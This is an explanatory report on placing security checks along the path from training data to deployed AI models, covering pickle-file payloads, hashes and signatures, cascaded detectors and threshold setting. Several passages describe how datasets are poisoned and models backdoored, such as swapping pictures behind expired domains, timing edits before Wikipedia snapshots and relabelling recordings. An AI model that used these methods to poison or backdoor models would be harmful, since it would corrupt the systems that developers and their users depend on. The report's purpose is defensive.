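# Where to place checks on AI models, training data and outputs before deployment

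## What is checked, and the path from source to use

Developers collect data, train an AI model on it and save the model as a file. Other people download the model, train it further, shrink it, connect it to other software and deploy it. Its output may then be run as a program or used to train another model. Carelessness or an attack can introduce faults at any of these steps, so organisations run checks along the way. They scan files for malicious code, filter data, verify signatures, test how the model behaves and review its output. What each check catches depends largely on the step at which it runs.

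In this report, an *artifact* is anything that passes along the path to deployment, such as a dataset, a model file or a piece of generated code. A *check* is a test of an artifact that returns a result. A *checkpoint* is a point on the path where an artifact may continue only if a check allows it. Machine learning engineers also use "checkpoint" to mean a copy of a model's weights saved during training, which this report calls a *snapshot*.

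### Model files, datasets and outputs, and their faults

A model consists mostly of numbers called *weights*, often billions of them, which training adjusts until the model produces useful output. A model file stores the weights and whatever a computer needs to load them. A model is *open-weight* if its developer lets others download that file.

Whether a model file can carry malicious code depends on its format. SafeTensors, which the model repository Hugging Face released in 2022, stores weight values and very little else. A file in pickle, the older format built into the programming language Python, is in effect a small program, a list of instructions that the computer executes to rebuild the saved object. Some of these instructions import and call a Python function, and the format hardly limits which one. An attacker can therefore write a call to the operating system into the file, and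 the command runs on the victim's machine as the model loads, before it produces any output. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *PickleBall* that about 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month still held pickle files in March 2025. In February 2024 researchers disclosed roughly one hundred models on Hugging Face with malicious payloads, one of several recent incidents that Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) list in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*.

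A model file with no malicious code can still hold a model that behaves badly. The model may explain how to build a weapon to anyone who asks. It may contain a *backdoor*, which means that it behaves normally until its input includes a certain rare trigger, and then does what the attacker trained it to do. Nobody can find such a fault by reading the file, so someone has to run the model to learn how it behaves. Cesarano and Monperrus distinguish artifacts that people or machines write as explicit logic, such as scripts, from artifacts produced by training, because a reader can infer what a script will do but can't infer what a model will do from its weights.

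A training dataset, the set of examples used to adjust a model's weights, can itself be hazardous. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a set of five billion image-text pairs that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. Somebody can also *poison* a dataset by planting examples in it to teach the model a particular bad behaviour. Very few may be needed. Cesarano and Monperrus cite an experiment in which contaminating 0.01% of a training set was enough to install a backdoor. The experiment used contrastive learning, in which a model learns to match related items such as images and captions, so the figure may not apply to a chatbot.

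An output is whatever the model produces in use. It can be harmful, such as an insult to a customer, or wrong, such as an invented refund policy. If the output is code, it can contain a security hole that nobody notices until the code is running.

### A running example

Suppose a software firm downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it on its own support conversations, and quantizes the result to 4 bits. The firm then uses the model to answer customers and to write patches, which are small changes to the code of its products.

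*Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. A firm might fine-tune a model on a few thousand support conversations so that it answers in the firm's tone and uses its product names correctly. The firm can let this training change all the weights, or it can freeze them and train a small additional file, an *adapter*, which works properly only with the exact model it was trained on. *Quantization* stores each weight with fewer bits, so that the model costs less to run. Four bits can distinguish only sixteen values, so a weight of 0.7313 might become 0.7. This shrinks a model with eight billion weights from about 16 gigabytes, at 16 bits per weight, to a little over 4.

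The table lists the steps in order, with a place at each where a check could stand.

| Step | What exists afterwards | What can go wrong | Where a check could stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Download the model | A model file and its helper files | The file is a forgery or contains malicious code | Before anyone loads it: verify the signature, scan the file, refuse unsafe formats |
| 2. Load it for the first time | A model that can run | Hidden code runs; the model has unsafe behaviour | Load it on an isolated machine and test its behaviour |
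| 3. Gather support conversations | A fine-tuning dataset | Passwords, personal data, abuse or planted messages | Before training: filter the dataset |
| 4. Fine-tune | Snapshots, then new weights or an adapter | The model picks up bad behaviour or refuses less | Test snapshots and the finished result |
| 5. Quantize to 4 bits | A smaller model file | Behaviour shifts | Test the 4-bit model |
| 6. Assemble and deploy | A service made of the model, its instructions, tools and filters | Somebody installs the wrong file or compromised software | Before launch: compare hashes, test the whole service |
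| 7. Answer a customer or write a patch | An output | A harmful or false answer, insecure code | Before the customer reads the answer or the patch goes into the product |
| 8. Log the conversation for reuse | New material for step 3 | Errors return as training data | Before the log enters the dataset |

In step 8, operators record what their systems produce and use the records for later fine-tuning, which makes the path a loop. A faulty answer that the checks miss can become a training example within months.

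The path also begins before step 1. Another company chose the original training data and trained the model, so the firm can examine only the finished file. The firm also doesn't see much of the software that handles the file. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a typical set of 48 open-source projects for building and running AI systems, traced their dependencies, and counted 11,508 software packages. For each line of code an operator deliberately chooses, dependencies bring in nearly four more.

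Not every place in the right-hand column needs to be a checkpoint. A firm may run a test and only record the result, in which case a bad artifact can still move on. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes barriers before training, fine-tuning and deployment. Each barrier lets an artifact through, blocks it, or quarantines it when there is too little evidence to decide. This is a position paper with a plan for an evaluation, so it argues for where barriers belong but does not measure how well they work there.

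### Hashes, signatures and error rates

Several of the checks in the table test only whether a file is the right one. They use a *hash*, a short value computed from the whole content of a file, which NIST, the US standards institute, likens to a fingerprint. Changing one weight from 0.5 to 0.6 in a file of several gigabytes produces a completely different hash. A *digital signature* also identifies who signed the file. The developer signs it with a secret key, and anyone who has the matching public key can verify the signature. *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, the US federal standard by Chen, Moody and colleagues, states that signatures serve "to detect unauthorized modifications to data" and to authenticate the signer. If a download site has tampered with the firm's model, for example, the developer's signature no longer matches the file.

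Neither tool can detect whether a file is malicious. A developer can sign a backdoored model as easily as any other. An attacker may also tamper with a file before it is signed. Early in 2026, attackers compromised the automated build process of LiteLLM, a software library for connecting applications to AI models, and published a release that stole cloud credentials. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that when a legitimate build system produces a malicious file, the signature on it is valid.

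A check that looks for faults can miss bad items or flag good ones. The *detection rate* is the share of bad items that it flags. If it flags nine of ten malicious files, the detection rate is 90% and the miss rate is the remaining 10%. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of good items that it flags. If it flags five of a hundred harmless files, that rate is 5%. Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall, a tool that analyses a machine learning library's source code to work out which functions a legitimate model made with that library needs, and refuses to load a pickle file that calls anything else. They tested it on 84 malicious models, some real and some made for the test, and on 252 harmless ones. It blocked all 84 malicious models, a detection rate of 100%, but also about 51 of the harmless ones, a false-alarm rate of 20.2%.

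Catching all 84 malicious files is good evidence that the tool works, but a tool that missed 3% of malicious files would still catch all 84 about one time in thirteen. The rates were also measured on a single collection and may differ on others. Kellas and colleagues expect attackers to start misusing functions that the tool permits.

The share of flagged files that are malicious depends on how common malicious files are, as well as on the two rates. If the firm ran such a tool over 10,000 files, ten of them malicious, then at the rates just given it would flag all ten along with about 2,000 harmless files. Only about one flag in 200 would point to a real attack. The tool would be working properly, but malicious files are so rare that even a modest share of the harmless ones far outnumbers them.

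### Why the position of a check matters

A check can examine only what exists when it runs. In step 1 the firm can scan the downloaded file, but it has not yet trained the model on the support conversations, so the scan cannot find what the model will learn from them. In step 3 it can filter the conversations, but it has no fine-tuned model to test yet. No test before launch can cover the exact answer a customer will receive next month. A check can also come too late. Testing behaviour requires loading the model, and loading a malicious pickle file runs the attacker's code, so scanning the file after the behaviour test is too late to protect the test machine.

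The result of a check describes the artifact as it was when it was checked. In software security, the gap between *time of check and time of use* is a known weakness, listed in MITRE's public catalogue as *CWE-367*. It occurs when a program checks the state of something before using it, but the state can change in between so that the result no longer holds. *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996) analyses the standard example, which comes from the Unix operating system. A program with full rights over the computer has to save some data in a file for an ordinary user. It first confirms with the system that the user may write to the file `/tmp/X`. Before the program opens the file, the user deletes `/tmp/X` and makes the same name point to the system's password file. Although the permission check was correct for the original file, the program now opens the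 password file and writes the user's data there.

The gap also does damage without an attacker. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces part of a major outage of Amazon's cloud in October 2025 to it. Several copies of one program updated the list of network addresses customers used to reach a database service. Each copy checked only once, at the start, that its plan for the list was newer than the one in place. One copy was then unusually delayed, and meanwhile another applied a much newer plan. The slow copy, relying on its outdated check, overwrote the new plan with the old one. A clean-up routine then deleted the old plan, which left the service with no addresses, and for almost three hours customers could not open new connections to it.

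Bishop and Dilger name two conditions for an exploitable flaw: there must be an interval between check and use, and an attacker must be able to change the checked object during it. The firm in the running example creates both conditions itself, because the interval lasts weeks and the firm changes the model during that time for legitimate reasons. If it tests behaviour after step 4 and quantizes in step 5, its test report accurately describes a file that no customer will use. The report doesn't show how much quantizing changes the behaviour, which the firm would have to measure. MITRE's usual advice, to lock the resource before checking it, helps only with the finished 4-bit file, because the firm downloaded the model in order to change it. The firm therefore has to test again after the last change.

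It also needs a way to detect changes, and names are unreliable for this. The attack in the Unix example works because the program refers to the file by a name, which the system looks up again each time. Models have the same problem. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, quantized versions often have the same name as the original. A test report filed under that name will therefore seem to cover both. Tan and colleagues would instead tie every claim about an artifact to its hash. The 4-bit file has a different hash from the file that the firm tested, so a checkpoint that looks for a test result under the new hash will find none.

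## How several checks work together

A firm that finds that one check misses too many bad items or flags too many good ones can add another. It then has to decide whether to reject an item when either check flags it or only when both do. Rejecting an item when either check flags it catches more bad items but also rejects more good ones.

### Reject if either flags, or only if both do

Suppose the firm in the running example wants to clean 20,000 logged support conversations before fine-tuning. Of these, 1,000 (5%) are unfit because they contain passwords or abuse. The firm has two checks. A word filter, which searches for suspicious words and patterns, flags 90% of the bad conversations but also 30% of the good ones. An AI reviewer, a language model that classifies each conversation as fit or unfit for training, flags 85% of the bad conversations and 10% of the good ones.

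We assume for now that the word filter and the AI reviewer err independently. The reviewer is then no more likely to miss a bad conversation that the filter missed than one it caught, and no more likely to flag a good conversation that the filter flagged than one it passed. If the firm rejects only conversations that both flag, it rejects 765 bad ones (85% of the 900 that the filter flagged) and 570 good ones (10% of the 5,700 that the filter flagged). If it rejects every conversation that either flags, it rejects 985 bad ones (the 900 plus 85% of the 100 that the filter missed) and 7,030 good ones (the 5,700 plus 10% of the other 13,300).

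| Rule | Bad ones rejected (of 1,000) | Good ones rejected (of 19,000) | Share of rejected items that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word filter alone | 900 (90%) | 5,700 (30%) | 13.6% |
| AI reviewer alone | 850 (85%) | 1,900 (10%) | 30.9% |
| Both must flag | 765 (76.5%) | 570 (3%) | 57.3% |
| Either suffices | 985 (98.5%) | 7,030 (37%) | 12.3% |

The last column is easier to follow in odds. Before any check, there is one bad conversation for every 19 good ones, so the odds that a given conversation is bad are 1 to 19. A flag multiplies these odds by the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate. For the word filter that is 0.90/0.30 = 3, which gives 3 to 19, or 3 in 22, about 14%. For the AI reviewer it is 0.85/0.10 = 8.5. If the errors are independent, the factors multiply:

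odds after two flags = (1/19) × 3 × 8.5 = 25.5/19

Out of every 44.5 conversations with two flags, 25.5 are bad, which is 57%.

The same method works for conversations that neither check flags. Passing the word filter multiplies the odds that a conversation is bad by the filter's miss rate divided by the share of good conversations it passes, which is 0.10/0.70, or one seventh. Passing the AI reviewer multiplies them by 0.15/0.90, or one sixth. Together, the two passes lower the odds from 1 bad conversation for every 19 good ones to 1 for every 798. The "either suffices" rule therefore leaves a very clean dataset, but it also discards more than a third of the good conversations.

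Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026) give these rates in *Agentic Security* and apply them to automated red-teaming, where software attacks a model and then scores which attacks worked. Their scoring tool had reported many successes, but most were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase the tool was matching. They recommend a second judge that reads only what the simple scorer flags. The 14% and 57% are what the formula predicts at plausible rates, and nobody measured them on a real system.

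The better rule depends on how much harm a miss does compared with a false alarm. Someone who has to read every reported jailbreak by hand will want to require both flags, since that cuts the number to read from 6,600 to 1,335 in the example. A firm that scans downloaded model files for malicious code will usually reject a file on either flag, because it can replace a harmless file more easily than it can clean up after an attack. If both checks must flag a conversation, the second needs to run only on the 6,600 that the filter flagged, and if either flag is enough, it needs to run only on the other 13,400.

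### Correlated misses

Much of the benefit of a second check depends on independence, which is a strong assumption. Suppose the error rates in the example stay the same, but the word filter also flags everything the AI reviewer flags. The conversations with two flags are then exactly those the AI reviewer flags, 850 bad and 1,900 good. If both flags are required, 31% of the flagged conversations are bad, the same as with the AI reviewer alone, instead of 57%. The "either suffices" rule is then equivalent to the word filter alone and catches 90% of bad conversations instead of 98.5%. Requiring both flags does catch more bad conversations than before, 85% instead of 76.5%, because the filter no longer misses any that the reviewer catches.

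Real pairs of checks lie somewhere in between. Some overlap is likely even if different people built the checks from different materials, because some bad items are harder to spot. Suppose half of the 1,000 bad conversations are so blatant that both checks catch all of them. To keep its overall rate of 90%, the word filter must then catch 80% of the subtle half, and the AI reviewer must catch 70%. Both miss 20% × 30% of those 500 conversations, which is 30, twice the 15 expected if the checks were independent.

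The overlap should be largest when the same model runs both checks. Noumi and colleagues argue that two checks using the same model family with different prompts tend to fail on the same inputs. In their formula, the more often the second check copies the first, the less its flag adds, until it multiplies the odds by exactly one and adds nothing. They call such a pair "one detector with extra latency". They recommend a second check that differs in an important way, such as using a model from another company, reading a different kind of evidence, or applying a fixed rule about a property the first model cannot fake. They base this argument on experience and the formula, and did not measure how often two prompts to one model fail together.

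*Escalate or Close* (Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen, 2026) studied fast AI models that sort web requests. The fast model closes most requests as harmless and *escalates* the rest to a slower, more thorough examination. Each model returns a probability that a request is an attack, and the request is escalated if that probability is above a *threshold* chosen by the operator. The researchers set the thresholds so that about 5% of harmless traffic was escalated. They also asked each of six models the question in four wordings, and tried escalating a request if either the probability was high or the four answers disagreed. With the same 5% limit, this caught fewer new attacks than using the probability alone, for all six models. Escalating requests because the answers disagreed used up part of the 5% and found too few attacks to make up for it.

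Combining two different models did not clearly help either. Across three pairs of models and seven kinds of attack, no pair caught significantly more than its better member alone. This is limited evidence against pairs, because the two best models in the study already caught at least 97.6% of every kind of attack, so a pair containing one of them had little room to improve. Adding a different sort of signal did help in one case. ModernBERT, a small language model trained on known attacks, escalated 81% of one kind of attack that it had never seen. That rose to 87% when the researchers also measured how far a request was from everything in its training data. For the other kinds, the rate changed by at most four percentage points.

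A human reviewer is also not always an independent second check. In *WebOverlay*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked people to mark which web page screenshots had a pop-up or banner covering the content. To save time, the researchers filled in the verdict of an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, for the annotators to confirm or correct. For 289 pages, the researchers collected labels again without showing the verdict. The two sets of labels differed on 12 pages, and on 11 of those the earlier label had agreed with the AI. An organisation that wants a person to catch a model's mistakes should therefore get the person's judgement before showing them the model's.

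A firm can easily measure overlap if it has a collection of known bad items, by running both checks on all of them and counting how many both miss. With 1,000 bad conversations and the rates above, both checks would miss 15 if their misses were independent. If they both miss 70 instead, the AI reviewer catches only 30 of the 100 conversations that the word filter misses, whatever its detection rate on the whole collection. Under the "either suffices" rule, the firm should use that 30% to decide whether to buy the AI reviewer.

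### In what order to run them

When each check can reject an item outright, the order does not change which items get through. It changes the bill, because an item that one check has stopped needs no further checks. Say that check A costs *a* per item and stops a share *p* of items, and check B costs *b* and stops a share *q*. These shares include false alarms, since a good item that a check stops also saves the cost of the next one. Running A first costs *a* + (1 − *p*)*b* per item on average. Running B first costs *b* + (1 − *q*)*a*. Subtracting one from the other shows that A should go first if *qa* < *pb*, which is the same as

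*a*/*p* < *b*/*q*

Each check gets a score, which is its cost divided by the probability that it stops an item. Of two checks, the one with the lower score goes first. The same rule works for any number of independent checks. If two adjacent checks are in the wrong order, swapping them lowers their combined cost without changing the cost of the other checks, because the same share of items still reaches the checks that follow. Repeating these swaps puts all the checks in order from lowest score to highest.

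Running a more expensive check first can save money. Suppose check A costs 1 cent and stops 2% of items, while check B costs 4 cents and stops 40%. Their scores, cost divided by the share of items stopped, are 50 and 10. Running A first costs 4.92 cents per item, and running B first costs 4.60. The saving is modest here. When faults are rare, it is even smaller and usually not worth debating, because nearly every item goes through all the checks in any order.

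Safety overrides the formula, which counts only the price of a check and leaves out the damage that the check itself may do. Suppose the firm tries out many downloaded models. An automated scan for malicious code costs a tenth of a cent per file and stops one file in 10,000, so its score is $10. A quick behaviour test costs $1 and stops one model in five, so its score is $5. The formula puts the behaviour test first, but that test loads the model and would set off a malicious pickle file before the scan could find it.

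Nobody knows the expected damage from the behaviour test, so the firm can't add it to the test's cost. It is simpler to order the checks by type. Checks that only read a file go first, checks that execute it follow, and the firm sorts by score within each group. This order should stay the same even on an isolated test machine, which limits the damage but doesn't stop malicious code that could tamper with the test result. Steps that alter the artifact also constrain the order. Stripping personal data out of a dataset changes its hash, so the firm has to compare the hash with the supplier's first.

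Overlap between checks can also make the formula give the wrong order, but only with three or more checks. For two checks, the comparison above is exact even if they overlap, because it uses only the share of items that each stops when it goes first. But if two of three checks are nearly identical virus scanners, the second scanner will stop almost nothing after the first has run, so the third check should go between them even if its score is worse. For each later place, the formula should therefore use the share a check stops of the items that reach it.

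Running checks one after another takes time, so when a customer is waiting for an answer, it may be better to run them all at once and pay for every one. A firm that always stops at the first flag also can't measure how much its checks overlap, because it never sees what the later ones would have returned. To measure this, it can run every check on a small random sample, provided that the checks that execute the file still run after the ones that read it. All of this concerns checks on one artifact at one point. A later section covers the questions raised by spreading checks over different steps of the path.

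### When a cheap check decides what an expensive one sees

A thorough check often takes too many resources to run on everything. Operators therefore build a *cascade*, in which they run a lighter check on every item and send only the suspicious ones to the thorough check. An item is rejected only if both checks flag it, so a cascade applies the "both must flag" rule with fewer resources. Bad items that the lighter check misses never reach the thorough one. If the lighter check flags 69 of 100 bad items, the cascade can catch at most 69, however good the thorough check is.

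Huang and colleagues measured how many detections can be lost when a cheaper check runs before a more accurate one. At Google, they built an accurate vision model to detect overlays, such as pop-ups and banners, that hide content from software that collects web pages. To save money, they tried running an older, cheaper image detector first. Their test set had 2,364 pages, 420 of them with an overlay. They varied the cheaper detector's threshold and recorded how many pages it passed to the accurate model and how many of the overlays it discarded.

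| Threshold of the cheap detector | Pages sent on | Overlays discarded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 98.9% | none |
| 0.20 | 88.6% | 5.0% |
| 0.30 | 62.6% | 21.0% |
| 0.40 | 46.7% | 31.0% |
| 0.50 | 36.4% | 39.8% |

No row in the table offers a good tradeoff. To keep every overlay, the cheap detector has to send nearly every page to the accurate model. At the 0.40 threshold, it sends on a little under half of the pages but discards 31% of the overlays before the accurate model can check them. The accurate model costs about $63 per million pages, so this threshold saves at most $34 per million, before the cost of the cheap detector itself. At the rate of overlays in the test set, it also discards about 55,000 pages with an overlay per million. Another cheap model gave nearly every page a score close to 0.5, so no threshold on it was useful. Huang and colleagues recommend running the accurate model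 on every page and keeping the cascade for peak load.

The result applies to two detectors that use little compute but rank pages badly, and neither was built or tuned for this purpose. A better detector might save more compute than it uses. The annotators who labeled the pages had also seen how Gemini 2.5 Flash classified them, and the accurate model was trained on Gemini 2.5 Flash's classifications, which may have shifted the percentages somewhat.

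Anthropic used a cascade that missed much less. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with its chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025, to estimate how often they risk distorting people's beliefs or leading people to hand over moral judgements and personal decisions. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations of negligible relevance, such as purely technical ones. A large model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest for severity. In a validation test, the small model kept almost 90% of the conversations that showed moderate or severe signs of such a risk, or of circumstances that can worsen it, such as a user in crisis.

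So the small model dropped a little over one in ten of the relevant conversations before they reached the large model. That is tolerable in a study of how common something is, because researchers can correct for a known loss. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076% of conversations. If the small model also lost a tenth of these, the true figure would be about 0.084%. The correction is rough, because the 90% covers moderate and severe signs of several kinds together, and the small model may lose more of one kind than another. Correcting the count does not help when a checkpoint has to stop bad items, because the missed items have still got through.

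An operator can estimate this loss by running the second check on a random sample of the items that the first check released, but the sample has to be large. In the earlier example, the word filter releases 13,400 conversations, 100 of them bad. A sample of 1,000 would contain about seven bad ones, too few to tell a miss rate of 10% from one of 15% with any confidence.

The study by Kisielewicz and colleagues examines the harder problem of how a cascade handles a kind of attack that its cheap check was not trained on. The researchers took real requests recorded while people browsed 692 websites and inserted attacks from seven known families into some of them. They withheld one family at a time from training and threshold setting, and used it as the new attack. The expensive stage of their cascade was Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that answers a question about a request with a probability.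 A cheap check ranked all the traffic and sent Jev the most suspicious 20%. The researchers set Jev's threshold so that the cascade as a whole escalated about 5% of harmless requests.

The hardest family was path traversal, in which the attacker uses sequences such as `../` to reach files outside the website's shared folder. Jev on its own escalated 99% of these attacks. That fell to 79% with ModernBERT in front, and to 19% with a simpler detector that counts short strings of characters. Both front detectors had been trained on the other six families, and neither was poor in general. ModernBERT escalated 55.4% of the traversal requests after that training, but 99.8% of the same requests when its training data included traversal attacks. An operator who measured detection only on familiar attacks would not have seen this weakness.

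The OWASP Core Rule Set, a public collection of hand-written rules for recognising attacks, did better as the first stage. It isn't trained on attack data, so withholding an attack family doesn't weaken it. With this rule set, the cascade escalated at least 89% of attacks in every family and 97% of path traversal attacks. On 423 exploits for vulnerabilities from 2025 and 2026, however, the same cascade escalated only 73%, compared with 98% for Jev alone. The gap was widest for authentication bypasses, which let an attacker in without a valid login, and the cascade escalated only 29% of them. These bypasses often look like ordinary use, and for 80% of them the rule set gave every request a score of zero, as it does with most harmless traffic.

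Kisielewicz and colleagues estimate that Jev would cost about $93,000 a year if it read everything on a service with ten million requests a day. The cascade saves about four fifths of that. Whether the saving is worth missing a quarter of the recent exploits depends partly on the cost of the slower examination that follows. If 5% of harmless traffic goes on to that examination, the examinations cost more in total than Jev once each one costs more than 20 Jev calls, or about a twentieth of a cent. A security analyst costs far more than that, so the cascade would reduce only the smaller of the two costs.

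These figures probably overstate Jev's performance somewhat. TypeSafe does not disclose Jev's training data, and the seven attack families are public, so Jev may have been trained on them. Jev also escalated 37% of requests that had the form of an exploit but a harmless value in place of the attack, which suggests that part of its 98% comes from recognising the form. The researchers measured only which requests were escalated. The next check still has to recognise the attack, so a cascade that escalates 97% of attacks may catch fewer.

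### Setting the thresholds together

The comparisons so far have mostly treated a check's error rates as fixed, but an operator who can adjust the threshold can trade one type of error for another. A lower threshold catches more bad items but also flags more good ones. With two checks, the best threshold for one depends on the other's threshold.

*Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested both ways of joining checks to recognise unsafe requests to models that read images and text. One check was a probe, a small classifier that reads numbers the model has already computed while processing the request, and it adds less than a millisecond. The other was a safety pass, which runs the model a second time with written safety rules and takes about a tenth of a second or more. The researchers chose the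 thresholds on separate data, aiming for no more than 5% false alarms. For SmolVLM2, the smaller of the two models tested, the detection rates on images the probe had not seen were as follows.

| Test set | Probe alone | Safety pass alone | Both must flag | Either suffices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSCBench | 34.9% | 10.1% | 4.2% | 20.6% |
| MSSBench | 40.3% | 26.0% | 16.9% | 23.4% |

In the last column, the pair catches less than the better check alone, even though it rejects whenever either check raises a flag. With unchanged thresholds, it would catch at least as much. But the two checks had to share the limit that each previously had to itself, so their thresholds became stricter, and the weaker safety pass took up part of the limit that the probe could have used better. The pair also caught less than the stronger check alone with the larger model. It saved little time, since the safety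 pass still had to run on more than 90% of requests.

Requiring both flags reduced false alarms to between 0% and 1.1%, far below the permitted 5%. Looser thresholds might have recovered some of the lost detection. The exact figures are uncertain because the thresholds were based on only a few hundred harmless examples per test set, but the lesson about sharing a false-alarm allowance follows from the arithmetic.

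A more systematic method is to search over combinations of thresholds. *CascadeFilter* (He, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) does this for a cascade that sorts documents by a question such as whether a review mentions a billing problem. A small model reads a few extracted passages. If its confidence is below one threshold, it reads the whole document. If its confidence is then below a second threshold, a large and expensive model, GPT-5.5, decides. Raising the first threshold sends more documents to the later stages and changes the mix of documents there, so the old second threshold may no longer be suitable.

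He and colleagues therefore listed up to 2,048 pairs of thresholds. They had GPT-5.5 label a random sample of the documents and used it to test which pairs kept the cascade in agreement with GPT-5.5 on at least 90% of documents. They chose the cheapest pair that passed. With so many pairs tested on one sample, some could pass by luck, so the method tests them in sequences. Each sequence fixes the first threshold and starts with the strictest second threshold, which sends the most documents to GPT-5.5 and so disagrees with it least. It then loosens the second threshold step by step and stops at the first failure. The permitted risk of a false pass is then spread across at most 32 sequences instead of 2,048 separate tests.

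Averaged over 13 tasks, the joint search reached 93.8% accuracy, while setting the thresholds one stage at a time reached 90.6% and cost 2.65 times as much. The joint search is plausibly better, but the size of the gain is uncertain. The cost figures are unaudited and assume a nominal price for the small model, and He and colleagues state that their stage-by-stage version still needs checking. The method should miss its target of 90% agreement with GPT-5.5 at most 5% of the time. It missed in 9 of 260 runs overall, but six of those misses were among the 20 runs on a single task.

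Accuracy is the wrong target for most of the checks in this report, because if 5% of conversations are bad, a filter that flags nothing is 95% accurate. On one of the tasks with a rare answer, He and colleagues' cascade was 90.7% accurate but averaged only 0.59 out of 1 on a score that weights the rare and common answers equally. A firm that searches for thresholds in this way should set the detection rate it needs on bad items, then find the cheapest pair of thresholds that achieves it.

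Even then, the result holds only for items like those in the sample. Kisielewicz and colleagues tested a rule that sets thresholds so that a model closes at most 5% of attacks on average. ModernBERT closed 1.2% of attacks from the families used to set the thresholds, but 65% of path traversal attacks when that family was withheld.

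## Checks on training data

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection, most of it copied from the web. Developers then fine-tune the model on much smaller datasets so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. A pretraining collection can hold hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read, so software does nearly all of the checking.

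A program downloads a document, such as a forum post about repairing a router, and filters keep or discard it. *Deduplication* removes exact and near copies, which would otherwise waste training time. The developer stores what remains, and weeks or months later a training program loads it.

| Point | What a check there can catch | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Sites with a bad record; a page that has changed since someone reviewed it | Bad text on a respected site |
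| Filtering | Unwanted subjects, abuse, passwords | Bad text that looks ordinary |
| Deduplication | One text pasted in many places | Planted texts that all differ |
| Storage | Any later change to the stored files | Text that was bad on arrival |
| Loading | The wrong version of the dataset, or one that skipped the filter | Text that was bad on arrival |

Deduplicating before filtering saves money because the filters have fewer documents to process. Both steps also change the dataset's hash, so after the last change the developer has to compute a new one for the training program to compare against.

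### Pages that change after review

Some datasets consist of links. LAION-5B, in which the Stanford researchers found abuse images, lists the web addresses and captions of pictures, and every developer who uses it has to download the pictures. Suppose a reviewer opens the links in January and finds nothing wrong, and a developer downloads the pictures in June. In the meantime, a site owner may have replaced some of them. Another may have let a domain name lapse, letting anybody buy it and serve new pictures from the old addresses. The reviewer's signature on the list is still valid because the list itself has not changed. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) describes this kind of attack, which works like the Unix attack on `/tmp/X`, with a web address in place of the file name.

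To catch changes made after the review, the reviewer can publish a hash of each picture next to its link. The developer then computes the hash of each downloaded file and discards any that don't match. This also discards files with harmless changes. If a site compresses its pictures more tightly, all their hashes change, and a text page may change with each new advert or comment, so the developer loses more good material as the list ages. Distributing copies instead of links avoids this loss, but it takes far more storage, and the distributor needs the right to share the copies.

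A hash also doesn't help if someone computed it from content that was already bad. Wikipedia, for example, publishes a copy of its articles on a regular schedule for developers to download. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which someone edits articles just before Wikipedia makes the copy, leaving volunteers no time to undo the edits. The article on the site may be corrected an hour later, but the published copy keeps the false version and has a valid hash. A developer could guard against this by using only versions of articles that had stood for about a week.

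### One hash for the whole dataset

After storing a dataset, the developer has to make sure that the training program reads the same data. A single hash of all the files would be enough for that, but a *hash tree*, or Merkle tree, can also show whether a particular document belongs to the dataset. The developer hashes each document, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash is left, the *root*. Changing a letter in one document changes its hash, then the hash of its pair, and so on up to the root. The developer signs the root, and the training program recomputes it before loading anything.

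To show that a document belongs to the dataset, the developer supplies the neighbouring hash at each level of the tree. Anyone can then hash upwards from the document and compare the result with the signed root. A dataset of 100 million documents requires 27 hashes, because 2^27 is the first power of two above 100 million. If the root no longer matches, the developer can find the altered document by following the hashes that differ between the old and new trees.

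*Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025), a single-author preprint, proposes such a tree for a dataset of about 9,600 recordings of passing vehicles. To show what tampering could do, Dahme first changed the label on 48 recordings from "truck" to "car". The resulting classifier mistook 95.7% of trucks for cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks made up only 2.7% of the recordings, so misclassifying all of them could lower accuracy by at most about 2.7 points. The 48 recordings were about a quarter of the roughly 182 trucks in the training data, which made the attack easier than it would seem from their share of the full dataset.

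In the proposed tree, each recording's hash covers its label as well as its sound. If somebody changes a label after the developer has signed the root, the training program finds a mismatch and stops. But if the labeler mislabels recordings before the root is signed, the root is valid and training goes ahead. A test of accuracy on trucks alone would then reveal the damage, but only after training.

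In *TAIBOM*, Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues (2025) propose extending the chain past the dataset. A developer would sign a hash of each version of the data and link it to the training code, settings and finished weights. Someone who later discovered that a dataset was bad could then look up which models were trained on it. Safronov and colleagues caution that "trusted" does not necessarily mean "secure".

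### How few poisoned documents are enough

An attacker can avoid the hashes by planting documents before the developer collects them. Researchers running earlier pretraining experiments assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models hard to poison because they train on so much text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and gave larger models proportionally more text, as developers normally do.

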